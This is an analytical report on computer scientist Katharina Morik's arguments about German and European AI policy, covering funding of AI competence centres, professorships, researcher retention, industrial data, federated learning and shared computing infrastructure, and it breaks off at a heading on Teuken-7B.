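# Katharina Morik on German and European AI strategy

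## Who Katharina Morik is and how German AI policy developed

Katharina Morik is a German computer scientist who has worked since the 1980s on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data rather than following hand-written rules. She founded the chair of artificial intelligence at TU Dortmund University in 1991 and held it until she retired in 2023. In 2018 she became joint head of one of five federally funded university centres for AI research, and she later coordinated the whole group. Since about 2019 she has also argued publicly about German and European AI policy. She wants permanent funding for research centres, more professors who develop AI methods, European control over data and computing power, and quick, practical certification under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI.

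### Career and offices

Morik earned her doctorate in Hamburg in 1981 and her habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, at TU Berlin in 1988, according to the Lamarr Institute's profile *Katharina Morik*. She first researched inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples. She later worked on support vector machines, a method for sorting data into classes, and on probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

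Her largest research programme started in 2011. It was a Collaborative Research Centre, a type of grant from the German Research Foundation (DFG), with twelve projects and a graduate school. Its subject was data analysis under tight resources, meaning how to run or even train a learned model on a device with little memory, energy or computing power. The programme ran for twelve years, the longest period the DFG allows.

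Morik's policy roles date from 2018. That August the competence centre ML2R (Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr) opened, and Morik led it with Stefan Wrobel, who also directs a data analysis institute near Bonn that belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research. The centre took the name Lamarr Institute in 2022. It brings together TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes. Morik was its spokesperson until 2022, and the institute now lists her among its emeritus directors.

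Morik held two other posts at the same time, according to the biographical note to her essay *Status quo der KI-Forschung in Deutschland*. She coordinated the German competence centres and their work with French partners, for which the two governments had signed a joint AI roadmap in Toulouse in October 2019. This work involved exchanging researchers, comparing curricula and helping one another with computing capacity. She also co-led the working group on enabling technologies and data science at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a forum for scientists, companies and the government. Anja Karliczek, then the federal research minister, co-chaired the platform.

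Morik's part in creating the policy is less clear. The Lamarr Institute credits her with initiating the five centres. In her own essay she writes only that the idea arose because Germany had few professors of machine learning and needed to gather them in a few places. The Berlin centre also grew out of two earlier ones, as idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick* shows, and the research ministry had funded one of those since 2014. The safest conclusion is that she helped shape a policy that had several origins. She also had a direct interest in it, since she led one of the centres for which she sought permanent funding.

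### The federal AI strategy from 2018 to 2026

Three ministries (research, economics and labour) drafted the federal AI strategy after an online consultation, and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018. Two days earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel had said in an interview that Germany and Europe must become the leaders in AI, a remark the government repeated in *AI – a brand for Germany*.

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) set three goals of equal rank: to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, to develop and use AI responsibly, and to embed it in society through law, ethics and public debate. The government limited the strategy to "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and did not pursue AI that matches human intelligence in general. The strategy listed five fields of AI and included machine learning only as part of pattern recognition.

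The government promised about 3 billion euros by the end of 2025, starting with 500 million from the 2019 budget. It expected business, research bodies and the Länder (the German federal states) to contribute at least as much again. Its pledges included a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs, at least 100 additional professorships, and a "virtual centre" with France.

In June 2020 the governing coalition added 2 billion euros for AI as part of its pandemic recovery package, which brought the planned total to 5 billion by 2025. The federal government updated its AI strategy that December in *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2020), drawing on this larger budget. The extra funds were to pay for supercomputers, access to data, and regional clusters of research and industry, and to strengthen the competence centres over the long term. The ministries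 still had to work out how to divide the additional 2 billion when the update appeared.

The next document came from one ministry alone. In late 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, the research ministry, or BMBF, published an action plan for AI. Its minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, wrote in the foreword that this was not a new AI strategy. It was an update of her ministry's share of the existing one, with at least 20 new measures on top of 50 already running and more than 1.6 billion euros over the parliamentary term. The ministry had received a good third of all dedicated federal AI money, so its yearly budgets give a fair idea of the pace:

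| Year | Research ministry's AI budget (million euros) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 |
| 2018 | 20.5 |
| 2019 | 41.9 |
| 2020 | 85.7 |
| 2021 | 120.2 |
| 2022 | 280.4 |
| 2023 | 427.2 (planned) |
| 2024 | 483.3 (planned) |

The ministry spent about 528 million euros over the first four full years of the strategy, 2019 to 2022, and planned about 910 million for the following two years. Most of the growth therefore came well after the headlines about billions.

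The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), the verbatim record of a committee hearing, contains opposing views on whether the action plan amounted to a renewed strategy. The committee's chair, Kai Gehring, said that Germany had updated its AI strategy in recent months. Jörg Bienert, president of the industry association KI Bundesverband, complained that the government had produced no update across ministries in four years. Bienert was more accurate about the 2023 plan, which covered only the research ministry's own field, but the four years he cited included the joint update of December 2020.

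A new government took office in May 2025 and reorganised the ministries, placing research in a ministry for research, technology and space under Dorothee Bär. The government's main programme in this area is the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, which treats AI as one of six key technologies, alongside quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, climate-neutral energy including fusion, and climate-neutral mobility. Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened its launch event in Berlin on 29 October 2025. The Lamarr Institute's *Apply, Access, Advance* (2025) reports that Wrobel, who formerly led ML2R with Morik, gave a keynote there and called for wider use of AI in industry.

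The emphasis of German AI policy has moved towards economic results. The first goal of the May 2026 AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is to generate 10 percent of German economic output with AI by 2030. The milestones include 4,000 German AI start-ups by 2030, four times the 2025 number, and at least three European laboratories for frontier AI, the most capable class of systems, by 2028. Every federal measure in the roadmap depends on available budget funds.

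The spending figures so far are incomplete. In the *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026), an answer to questions from the Greens, the German Federal Government reported direct payments for AI under the agenda of about 204 million euros in 2025 and about 30 million in the first three months of 2026, with about 178 million more committed. The government warned against drawing firm conclusions from the 204 million figure, which leaves out cross-cutting measures and some research fields and so is not directly comparable with the 483 million planned for 2024.

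As of late 2026, the spending period of the 2018 strategy and its 2020 update is over, though some of their programmes continue; award payments for Humboldt professors in AI run until 2031. The 2023 action plan belonged to a ministry that no longer exists in that form. The Hightech Agenda is the active programme, and the government intends to revise its roadmap regularly. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the government, welcomed the agenda's choice of a few key technologies, according to the German Federal Government's *The High-Tech Agenda Germany*. But the commission also judged Germany's position in AI comparatively weak, as the government acknowledges in its *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026).

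### Competence centres and how the state pays for research

The five university competence centres are BIFOLD in Berlin, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, the Tübingen AI Center, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and the Lamarr Institute in Dortmund and Bonn. Officials usually count six centres by including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988. The 2018 strategy built on earlier work, since the government wrote there of developing its "existing" centres further. Each centre is meant to do research, train young scientists, and work with companies and smaller institutions in its region. The reasoning behind the centres is what Morik calls critical mass, meaning enough excellent researchers in one place to make progress and attract others from abroad.

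Morik cares as much about the form of funding as about the amount. Under project funding, a ministry or agency approves a particular task for a fixed period. The recipient hires people on contracts tied to that period, and when it ends, the money for posts and equipment stops unless a new application succeeds. Morik's own Collaborative Research Centre, for example, could not be extended beyond twelve years, whatever the quality of its work. Under institutional funding, the state supports an organisation continuously, so the organisation can offer permanent posts and start work that will outlast any single grant.

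German federalism makes the second kind difficult to arrange for a university centre because universities are the responsibility of the Länder. The federal research ministry and the Länder jointly give institutional funding to four big organisations outside the universities: the Max Planck Society, the Fraunhofer Society, the Helmholtz Association and the Leibniz Association. The federal government set out this division in *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (2025), another answer to the Greens. The Lamarr Institute falls on both sides of this division because its partners are two universities and two Fraunhofer institutes.

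In the 2020 update, the government promised to make funding for the five university centres permanent, jointly with the Länder and on condition of an excellent scientific evaluation. It has been vaguer about other long-term support. When the Greens asked in 2025 how it would finance AI research over the long term to reach critical mass, the government referred them to its reply on networks of excellence. The only new example in that reply was a research cluster in Darmstadt funded for seven years, which is long for a German project grant but still a fixed term.

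### Her public statements

Morik's record on policy is small, and much of it dates from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. The fullest early text is the essay she wrote for Plattform Lernende Systeme. It has no printed date, but it mentions the Toulouse roadmap of October 2019 and uses publication figures up to 2018, so it probably dates from late 2019 or 2020. *How important is German AI research worldwide?*, an interview with her for the same forum, covers the same questions with the same rankings and nearly the same sentences. The two are best treated as one statement rather than as independent evidence of her views.

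In March 2020 Morik wrote a guest article for the *Handelsblatt Journal*, a business publication, on how Germany could reach excellence in AI. *Katharina Morik calls for additional AI professorships for competence centers* (2020), a short notice from ML2R, summarizes the article. The institute wrote the notice, so its wording cannot be quoted as hers.

Her views also appeared in two magazines, *Humboldt Kosmos* (Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, 2020) and *VDE dialog* (the electrical engineering association VDE, July 2022). In both, only passages in direct speech can count as her wording. A later essay on Europe for Plattform Lernende Systeme appears to date from early 2025.

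She also gave a television interview to *PlusMinus*, a business programme of the public broadcaster ARD. The broadcast date is unconfirmed, but the report on it, *AI in Industry*, appeared under the Lamarr Institute's name, which suggests 2022 or later. *AI in Industry* opens with the programme's findings that German industry is using more AI but not to its full potential, because companies lack suitable data and specialists and face internal barriers. These are the journalists' conclusions as the institute relays them, not statements by Morik, though she may well agree.

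### The Bundestag hearing of 15 May 2024

Morik's most direct contribution to lawmaking was an appearance before the Bundestag's committee on education, research and technology assessment. The hearing was about motion 20/8414, which called for strengthening AI as a key technology for Germany's future. The CDU/CSU, the conservative group then in opposition, had introduced the motion in September 2023. Thomas Jarzombek, who spoke for the CDU/CSU, complained that getting the hearing had required a rule of procedure he had never had to use before.

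Seven experts took part. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2024), the session's agenda, lists in footnotes which parliamentary group proposed each of them, though a nomination is not evidence of party allegiance. The Greens, then in government with the SPD and FDP, proposed Morik. The SPD proposed Wolfgang Nagel of TU Dresden and Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, and the CDU/CSU proposed Bienert and Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt. The FDP proposed Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association, and the AfD proposed Boris Hollas of the Dresden University of Applied Sciences.

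Several of the seven had a stake in the matter. Nagel was a director of one of the five competence centres, Morik had led another, and Kersting told the committee that he was an investor in the German AI company Aleph Alpha. A CDU-led government had produced the 2018 strategy, so praise for it from an expert whom the Greens had invited was useful to the CDU, by then in opposition, and Jarzombek was quick to point to such praise.

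Each expert had three minutes for an opening statement. In the rounds that followed, each group had five minutes for both its questions and the answers. Hollas and Bienert's association also submitted written opinions. The record lists none from Morik, so the source for what she told the committee is the transcript, which contains obvious errors in technical names. It has "ALICE" for what must be ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, and "Lamarr 2" where she almost certainly meant Llama 2, a language model from the American company Meta.

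## Permanent research centres and more professors

Morik calls for permanent centres and more professors because she believes individual researchers can no longer keep up in AI. She made most of her case between late 2019 and 2022. She repeated it at the Bundestag hearing in 2024, but put more weight on the contracts of younger researchers.

### The critical mass argument

In her essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Morik wrote that AI research as the work of individuals is "nicht mehr zielführend" (roughly, no longer productive). In her *Handelsblatt Journal* article *Wie erreichen wir in Deutschland KI-Exzellenz?*, Morik (2020) explained that this is because machine learning has many specialisms and a centre needs all of them in one place. It also needs colleagues nearby in statistics, database theory, algorithms, software development, computer architecture and electrical engineering.

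The same article includes an example from Morik's own Collaborative Research Centre. Nico Piatkowski, a doctoral student there, adapted a demanding type of probabilistic model to processors so simple that they cannot represent real numbers, and proved guarantees for the approximation. Such work draws on both learning theory and chip design.

Morik based her idea of a competitive centre's size on the United States and China, where she said a single location has about 20 AI professorships. In her interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, she said one university has about 20 professors, each with computing equipment and postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but no professorship yet). She named no universities and cited no source for the number, although her article has footnotes for its publication rankings. The figure probably describes a few leading departments rather than typical universities.

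Morik objects to short grants because a centre of that size takes years to build. She wrote that Germany needs more than fixed-term project funding to compete with China and the US. Her models of long-term support were the Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes. She also praised the DFG's Collaborative Research Centres, which are long project grants, so she seems to care more about how long funding lasts than about its legal form.

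Morik's long-term aim was machine learning at nearly every university, not only at the centres. She pointed to demand from employers, who advertised 543 jobs for machine learning experts in Germany in February 2020. Universities also train the schoolteachers and vocational instructors who pass the subject on. But she argued that Germany had too few excellent candidates to spread new professorships evenly, so it should first build up some strong places and let them train people for the rest.

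Morik asked for more professorships and for relief, presumably from teaching and administration, for professors with strong research records. The ML2R notice presented more professorships as the only way to keep strengthening the centres, a stronger claim than her own text makes.

The weakest step in Morik's argument is from larger groups to better research. Germany gains from gathering professors in fewer universities only if output per researcher rises with the size of the group, and Morik gave no figures for that in either text. The rankings she cited may even be evidence against it. In data that end in 2018, before the centres could have had much effect, Germany came sixth in the world for AI publications and third for citations. But those rankings cover AI as a whole, and Morik's concern was machine learning, in which Germany had few professors.

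### What the centres received

According to Morik, the research ministry originally planned to spend about 64 million euros on the centres from 2019 to 2022, and Karliczek then announced that she would double it. The original sum is 16 million euros a year, or about 3 million for each of the five university centres.

Permanent funding required an agreement in the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where the federal and state governments settle how to share research costs. Under the terms in GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), the federal government would pay up to 50 million euros a year for all five centres once they had passed their scientific review, with a ceiling for each centre of between 7.5 and 12.5 million. The state where a centre is based would match the federal contribution. GWK planned to start the new funding in January 2022, but it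 began only on 1 July, according to Schmitz-Kuhl's *Ready, Set, Research!* (2022) in the magazine *VDE dialog*.

| Arrangement for the five centres | Million euros per year |
|---|---|
| Federal project funding as first planned, 2019 to 2022 | about 16 |
| The same after the promised doubling, if it covered all four years | about 32 |
| Federal institutional funding from July 2022 | up to 50 |
| Institutional funding including the states' share | up to 100 |

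The states therefore match the federal money, which Schmitz-Kuhl did not mention. With their share, an average centre could receive up to 20 million euros a year, or 1 million for each of 20 professors, though it must also pay for computers, training and public outreach. These figures are ceilings, and GWK announced no yearly increase to keep up with rising salaries.

Schmitz-Kuhl called the AI strategy's 5 billion euros 100 times larger than the centres' 50 million, but the 50 million is an annual amount and the 5 billion covers seven years. Spread evenly over 2019 to 2025, the 5 billion comes to about 714 million a year, and 50 million is 7 percent of that. The centres' share over the whole seven years was probably 5 or 6 percent, because they received less before mid-2022. The 5 billion was also not meant for research alone, since the strategy had twelve fields of action.

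Staff at the centres still wondered why the "flagships" of German AI research received so little. "I'd like to know where all the money is going," Morik told the magazine. Part of the answer is that ministries had not yet spent most of it. Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament, had asked the government a similar question in September 2021 and learned that ministries had budgeted almost 3.5 billion euros for the strategy but had spent only 346.5 million. Just under 1 billion of the budget belonged to the economics ministry. At that point slow spending was at least as large a problem as how ministries divided the money.

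The current federal government has shown little interest in a central plan for the centres. When the Greens asked in December 2025 how it would overcome the fragmentation of AI research funding, it replied only with general remarks, including a reminder of the federal division of powers. Some states act on their own. In September 2026 the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Kultur, Bundes- und Europaangelegenheiten Mecklenburg-Vorpommern announced a long-term footing for an AI centre in Rostock, which is not one of the five (*KI-Zentrum in Rostock wird auf langfristige Grundlage gestellt*, 2026). This is the kind of security Morik asked for, but each additional centre makes it harder to concentrate researchers in a few places.

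### The hundred professorships

The 2018 strategy did not define what would count as one of its 100 additional AI professorships. At the beginning of May 2022 came the announcement that the programme had filled them. Only 15 were at the university competence centres, mainly in Munich and Tübingen, according to Schmitz-Kuhl. (A subheading in the article gives the impression that only 15 of the 100 were filled at all, which its text does not support.)

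The reason was that most centres could not advertise new posts until their institutional funding began. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had enough money of their own, and the political will, to go ahead earlier. The other centres did not start what Morik called the "hunt" for the few available experts until the summer of 2022.

If all 100 professorships had gone to the five centres, each would have gained 20, the number Morik ascribed to American and Chinese competitors. Only 15 went there, an average of three per centre. Some centres had just a handful of professors in total. The figures support her on this point, because Germany created professorships on the scale her argument required but placed most of them elsewhere.

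Morik also doubted that the 100 were the right kind of professor. She said Germany needs "people who work in AI themselves" and develop new methods, not "hyphenated" AI professors from other disciplines who only use AI. In 2022 it was unclear whether the 100 met that standard. The distinction fits her wider argument, since a department that wants to train students to develop new methods needs professors who do so themselves.

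The line is hard to draw in practice. Morik's own Collaborative Research Centre took its data from medicine, physics, traffic, logistics and production, and a researcher who adapts a learning method to hospital data may be doing both kinds of work. Morik does not dismiss applied research either. At the 2024 hearing she called for interdisciplinary work with fields such as medicine and education, and saw many career opportunities there for young researchers.

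The Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI shows how broadly the government uses the term "AI". It brings leading researchers to Germany from abroad and is worth 5 million euros for experimental work or 3.5 million for theoretical. In 2020 the aim was to fill up to 30 posts within five years, and Humboldt Kosmos (2020) stated that they would cover the social, economic, ethical and legal sides of AI as well as the technology. Universities had filled 20 by the end of 2024. Humboldt-Stiftung's *Die Wissenschaftsfreiheit am Leben zu halten, ist unser aller Aufgabe* (2025) lists one AI winner for that year, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who moved from Oxford to Potsdam. By Morik's distinction, her professorship is for research about AI rather than for developing its methods, though the programme included law from the start.

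### Competing with the United States for researchers

Morik said a centre has to be attractive to recruit good people, but needs to have good people already to be attractive. "It's a real dilemma," she told Schmitz-Kuhl, and she thought a normal job advertisement would not solve it. If she is right, Munich and Tübingen, which started early, would keep an advantage over Dortmund and Dresden long after all five centres had the same kind of funding.

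By 2024 she had come to believe that everything depended on postdocs. According to the Bundestag transcript, she told the committee that the best postdocs from her Collaborative Research Centre had gone to America and founded start-ups there. She said they left because German universities offered them only fixed-term contracts, which made it impossible to plan their lives. Venture capital, she said, was not the reason.

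Besides permanent posts, she wanted experienced postdocs to have their own access to equipment and travel money, and the right to examine students, without depending on the professor who holds the chair. As a professor she had always approved such requests, but she considered this dependence inappropriate for people with their qualifications. In her opening statement she had said it was important that postdocs at the centres can always have permanent contracts. It is unclear from her wording whether she was describing current practice or making a demand.

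She said that in France and Italy, unlike in Germany, the national research organisations CNRS and CNR give postdocs permanent contracts. CNRS does award permanent research posts by competition, but France also employs many postdocs on fixed terms. The contrast with America is even weaker, because universities there also hire postdocs for limited periods and normally grant professors tenure only after several years and a review. Her argument is also open to doubt because her own example is of people who leave to found companies, and they are not obviously looking for job security.

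Boris Hollas told the committee that contracts were only part of the problem. He argued that German industry makes too few offers to AI experts, while American companies offer far more jobs. Ute Schmid agreed with Morik that some of the best postdocs leave for the US. She linked the vacant Humboldt professorships to bureaucracy and to how researchers abroad see German science. Kristian Kersting named access to computing power as a further cause, saying that the question keeps coming up in his experience of the selection committee.

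Nobody at the hearing had numbers. When the Greens asked in 2025 how many AI experts trained in Germany had moved abroad, the German Federal Government answered that it had no data either. The claim that fixed-term contracts drive researchers away therefore rests on the experience of people like Morik. Her experience is relevant because she supervised the researchers in question, but it cannot show how common such cases are or how much a permanent contract would change.

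The government does have figures for its recruitment programmes:

- It expects to spend about 85 million euros on prize money for the AI Humboldt professorships between 2020 and 2031, of which about 40 million falls after 2025.
- Three graduate schools, the Zuse Schools, receive about 25 million euros from 2021 to 2027. They have supported 420 master's and doctoral students so far, and 58 percent of those supported in 2024 were foreign citizens.
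- A networking programme for researchers abroad, Postdoc-NeT-AI, has reached 537 people since 2020. At least 23 of them later took a longer-term job in Germany. The programme cost about 217,000 euros in 2025.

None of these programmes creates permanent posts for postdocs who are already in Germany, which was Morik's main request.

Politics in the United States may help Germany attract researchers. Schmid had suggested in May 2024 that interest in moving to Germany might change after the American election that November. A year later Robert Schlögl, president of the Humboldt Foundation, described the Trump administration's treatment of universities as an unprecedented break. He said the foundation could offer more top researchers temporary shelter and work if it had extra money, but added that the purpose was not to poach the best people. These temporary places would not meet Morik's demand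 for permanent ones.

### French partners and unpaid coordination

Morik's ties with French colleagues go back to the 1980s, when Germany gave machine learning little support. She ran European projects and a summer school with a laboratory at the University of Paris-Sud, and in 1986 she helped found the workshop that became the main European conference on machine learning. When both countries set up AI centres, she wanted to build on these contacts. In the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview she described exchanges in which scientists would spend about four weeks thinking intensively together. The German and French centres met in Würzburg in 2019 and planned another meeting in Munich for 2020.

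The results seem to have been modest. Morik told the committee in 2024 that the cooperation had mainly brought doctoral students into contact through workshops on particular topics. The two sides had also given each other access to computers, but her plan to properly coordinate their computing needs and grant applications had not been carried out. Antonio Krüger, who heads DFKI, was blunter. He said at a Science Media Center press briefing in March 2021 that politicians had promised a great deal when they renewed the Franco-German treaty, and very little had come of it. He suspected political reasons, since both countries had good researchers and ideas.

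Inside Germany, Karliczek set up a coordination office for the centres and put Morik in charge, but did not fund it adequately. Schmitz-Kuhl paraphrases this complaint and adds that Morik made it with some annoyance. She is on record telling the committee in 2024 that coordination must have money, because professors meet anyway but doctoral students and postdocs need help getting to know one another.

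She mainly proposed a common fund that the centres could draw on for joint work on a topic without applying separately for every project, while still following the rules on public money. She said the centres had repeatedly asked for such a fund. She wanted new sites such as hessian.AI, the centre in Hesse to which Kersting belongs, to join the group after the same "terribly laborious" application and review that the others had gone through. She also told the committee that the centres had so far supported start-ups and informed the public more or less after hours.

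Her later essay in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe* repeats several of these complaints about Europe as a whole. She wrote that contact points for companies often exist only as temporary single projects, and that the centres' networks need adequate and flexible support. "It's about more than just nice meetings and photos for the press!" she added. The German centres had had permanent funding for almost three years by then, but it had evidently not solved the problem of paying for cooperation between them.

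### Objections and evidence

Klaus-Robert Müller, co-director of the Berlin centre BIFOLD, disagreed with Morik about competition. He told Schmitz-Kuhl that he had always exchanged information with colleagues, and that some rivalry between the centres could stimulate their research. But he agreed that a coordinated approach and a common public image would be useful. He considered the amount of funding more important than how the centres are organised, and said his colleagues in Montreal received at least ten times as much as his centre in Berlin. If he is right, better coordination would close only a small part of the gap.

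In 2021 Thomas Sattelberger, then research spokesman for the FDP in the Bundestag, called DFKI, the oldest of the centres, a dinosaur, "sluggish and hardly innovative", and criticised it for developing prototypes instead of bringing products to market. DFKI has been large and well established for decades, so his criticism suggests, contrary to Morik's argument, that size and permanence can make an institution slow. But Sattelberger was judging DFKI on its products, and the claim about critical mass concerns research. DFKI also does 90 percent of its projects in close cooperation with industry. On commercial results, Morik answered that the centres could not train enough skilled people to carry AI expertise into companies.

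At the 2021 briefing, Krüger called for a network of a few top institutions in Europe and opposed spreading grants thinly across the continent. But he warned against neglecting ordinary university departments, since their broad, solid teaching was one reason Germany did so well. Matthias Bethge, who directed the Tübingen AI Center, told the same briefing that young scientists dream of places like DeepMind and OpenAI. He said the strength of these places was a new way of working, in which researchers, programmers and machine learning engineers cooperate closely. His account supports Morik's view that individuals no longer suffice, but it casts doubt on measuring a centre's strength by its number of professorships.

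Most of the people who agreed with Morik about permanent funding had a stake in it, as she did. Erhard Rahm, a co-founder of the Dresden/Leipzig centre, took almost the same position in 2020, telling Humboldt Kosmos that "what we now need is permanent funding and new AI professorships". Kersting also welcomed the five centres' permanent status in 2021. His own centre, hessian.AI, was not among them but later became a candidate for permanent status. Their agreement shows that the demand was common among AI researchers, but not that concentration raises output.

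Morik's verdict on the centres has varied. In 2022 she said that outstanding individual achievements had not yet combined into a stable, networked system. Two years later she told the Bundestag committee that all the centres were fulfilling their tasks in research, transfer to industry, public information and networking, and she criticised the CDU/CSU for forgetting this success in its motion. She may have seen progress in between, since permanent funding had begun. She gave no figures on publications, appointments or start-ups either time that would allow a comparison.

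One way to test her argument is to compare the centres' research output per head before and after 2022. Munich and Tübingen gained professors before the other three, so the comparison could show whether larger groups do better. It would have to account for Munich and Tübingen already being strong and being in wealthy states.

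## European data, computing power and the role of language models

Professors also need data and computers, and Morik wants Europe to have more control over both. The ability to develop and run important digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers is often called digital sovereignty. Morik did not use the term in her essay on Europe or in her answers at the 2024 hearing, but her statements cover control of data, access to computers and possession of models. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a German manufacturer can keep its data at home but analyse it with an American model, and a European supercomputer can run on American chips.

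### Industrial and multilingual data

In her essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Morik called the data of German companies a "treasure trove" that, with suitable processing, could yield better large language models for practical applications. Large language models learn to process and produce language from very large amounts of text, and they can operate other software. Morik thought Europe could beat the United States and China in this area because of its strong industrial production and many languages.

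She therefore wants code to be open, writing that open source helps development, but she says this does not apply to data, which Europe and especially Germany should watch closely. She did not explain the difference further. The likely reason is that competitors can rewrite a program but cannot recreate a machine builder's twenty years of sensor readings.

At the hearing in May 2024, Morik had seemed to ask for the opposite. According to the Bundestag transcript, she called twice for open source, open data and open services from the competence centres, so that everyone could use what they produce. The two positions are compatible if publicly funded research data are open and company data are not. Morik did not make that distinction in either place, and it would be hard to apply when a centre trains a model on a company's data and then wants to publish the model.

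Morik wants scientists to have more access to the large online platforms. She told the committee that Europe should press for them to be able to run A/B tests there, in which two groups of users see different versions of a service. She was concerned about recommendation systems that let a product, opinion or news item with a slightly better rating crowd out all the others. She said this polarises opinion and holds back start-ups.

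Europe's languages are probably a weaker advantage than its industrial data. Much of the text in those languages is on the public web, where American and Chinese companies can collect it too. Industrial data are harder to obtain. Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI, who contributed to the same collection as Morik, wrote that AI systems should also learn from tables, series of measurements and process models. He called these the most important data of large German AI users such as SAP and Siemens.

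The legal scholar Ruth Janal, another contributor, pointed out that EU data protection rules sometimes prevent developers from training on representative data. This affects patient records more than vibration readings from a machine. For factories, the bigger difficulty is that each company holds only its own part of the data. Companies have as much reason to keep their data from German competitors as from American ones, and Morik's essay does not explain how anyone would combine it.

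Wolfgang Nagel also spoke of a huge data treasure, but he meant public research data. He told the committee that the National Research Data Infrastructure, a programme to organise such data, receives about 1 billion euros. He wanted to bring its community together with AI researchers. That would be easier, since the state already pays for the data, but it would not open up the company records Morik had in mind.

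### Federated learning and edge AI

Federated learning lets several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. A coordinating computer sends every site the same model. Each site trains its copy on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's numerical settings. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Edge AI means running a model on a device close to where the data are produced, such as a sensor or a machine controller, instead of in a data centre.

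Three factories that use the same type of milling machine could train a common model to recognise a worn tool by its vibrations. With federated learning, they would exchange only the changes to the model. With edge AI, a small computer on each machine would then run the finished model and stop the machine when a tool wears out.

In her essay, Morik equated federated learning with edge AI. She wrote that Germany is particularly well known for federated learning, "also known as edge AI", and then described embedded systems that collect data on site in real time and use it to optimise production and logistics. At the hearing she noted that nobody had mentioned federated learning, which she considered very important for German industry, and again described it in terms of small distributed devices. The two do overlap in her field, where the devices that hold the data may also do some of the training.

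Federated learning and edge AI affect sovereignty differently. Federated learning lets companies train a model together without handing over their data. Edge AI reduces delays and dependence on a cloud connection, but the model on the device may still come from a foreign supplier that trained it on pooled data. *Industrial AI* (2025), a white paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommends combining edge systems with a central platform, either in the cloud or on the company's own premises. If a factory does this, whether outsiders can see its data depends on who runs the platform.

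Federated learning also has limits. The sites must record their data in compatible ways, and the changes they send can reveal something about the data behind them. So far it is better proven for specialised models, like the one for worn tools, than for the large language models for which Morik expected the data to be valuable.

### A "CERN of AI"

Morik wrote in her essay that the AI centres cannot expand without enough computers, and that these should have varied architectures so that researchers can experiment. She wrote that linking them through the network of centres would be "the much-vaunted CERN of AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. Her idea seems to have grown out of the way the German and French centres helped one another with computing.

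Morik wants to connect many smaller machines, unlike CERN, whose main accelerator is one huge machine. A network suits her own kind of research. In the abstract of her chapter (*Resource-Aware Machine Learning*, 2025), she recommends choosing models for their low resource consumption and stresses that this depends on the hardware, so researchers need different kinds of machines to compare models. A network is less suitable for training a very large language model. That takes thousands of similar chips constantly exchanging results over very fast connections, so a distant centre with different hardware would add little.

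At the hearing Jörg Bienert wanted dedicated AI computers that companies could use too. German start-ups, he said, more or less have to rely on American cloud services because there are hardly any alternatives. Bienert (2024), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des KI Bundesverbandes*, cited a European Commission finding that the EU depends on other countries for 80 percent of its digital services, products, infrastructure and intellectual property. He argued that computing power and large models should be open to everyone, like motorways. His association had presented a 260-page plan for this to the economics ministry more than a year earlier and learned that there was no money. (The transcript gives the project's name as "Lärm", the German word for noise, where he evidently said LEAM.)

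Kristian Kersting called for a national strategy for AI computing. Germany's research supercomputers serve all the sciences, and he did not want AI models to compete with weather models for time on them. His centre had built a machine with about 700 graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on, and he contrasted this with the 10,000 at Meta.

Boris Hollas doubted that the state should pay for such machines in Germany. He said that training a large language model would occupy a research supercomputer for weeks and keep doctoral students from their work. If Europe wanted a computer for this, it should build one jointly in a country with cheaper electricity, such as Norway, where power costs a third less. He advised companies to use commercial cloud services, which offer products tailored to them. This might save money, but it would deepen the dependence that worried Bienert.

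Nagel's view was closest to Morik's. He wanted several medium-sized systems that many researchers could easily use, and did not believe in a single AI computer for 450 million euros. He also opposed planning a CERN-style machine at that point, because he expected the demand for ever larger computers to fade within five years. He thought researchers would then download large open models and refine them with specialised knowledge on smaller systems.

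The EU has instead set out to build very large sites. In early 2025 it launched InvestAI, a 200-billion-euro investment plan intended partly to finance "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Germany did not yet have one in December 2025, but the Federal Government hoped to win at least one. The government said the European Commission expected each to cost 3 to 5 billion euros to build and run, or 7 to 11 times the price of the computer that Nagel thought too big. Private operators must raise most of the money, so researchers would probably compete with paying customers for computing time. Smaller "AI factories", which scientists will be able to use, were also still being planned at existing computing centres in Stuttgart and Jülich.

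A European programme called RAISE is closer to Morik's idea. It is a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data, talent and research funding, with 108 million euros for its pilot phase, at most 4 percent of the cost of one gigafactory. When the Greens asked what role Germany would play in RAISE, the government referred them to its general remarks, which include a warning against duplicating work at European level. The Greens also cited a Commission estimate that the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Linking the centres would make better use of Europe's capacity but add little to it.

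### Teuken-7B

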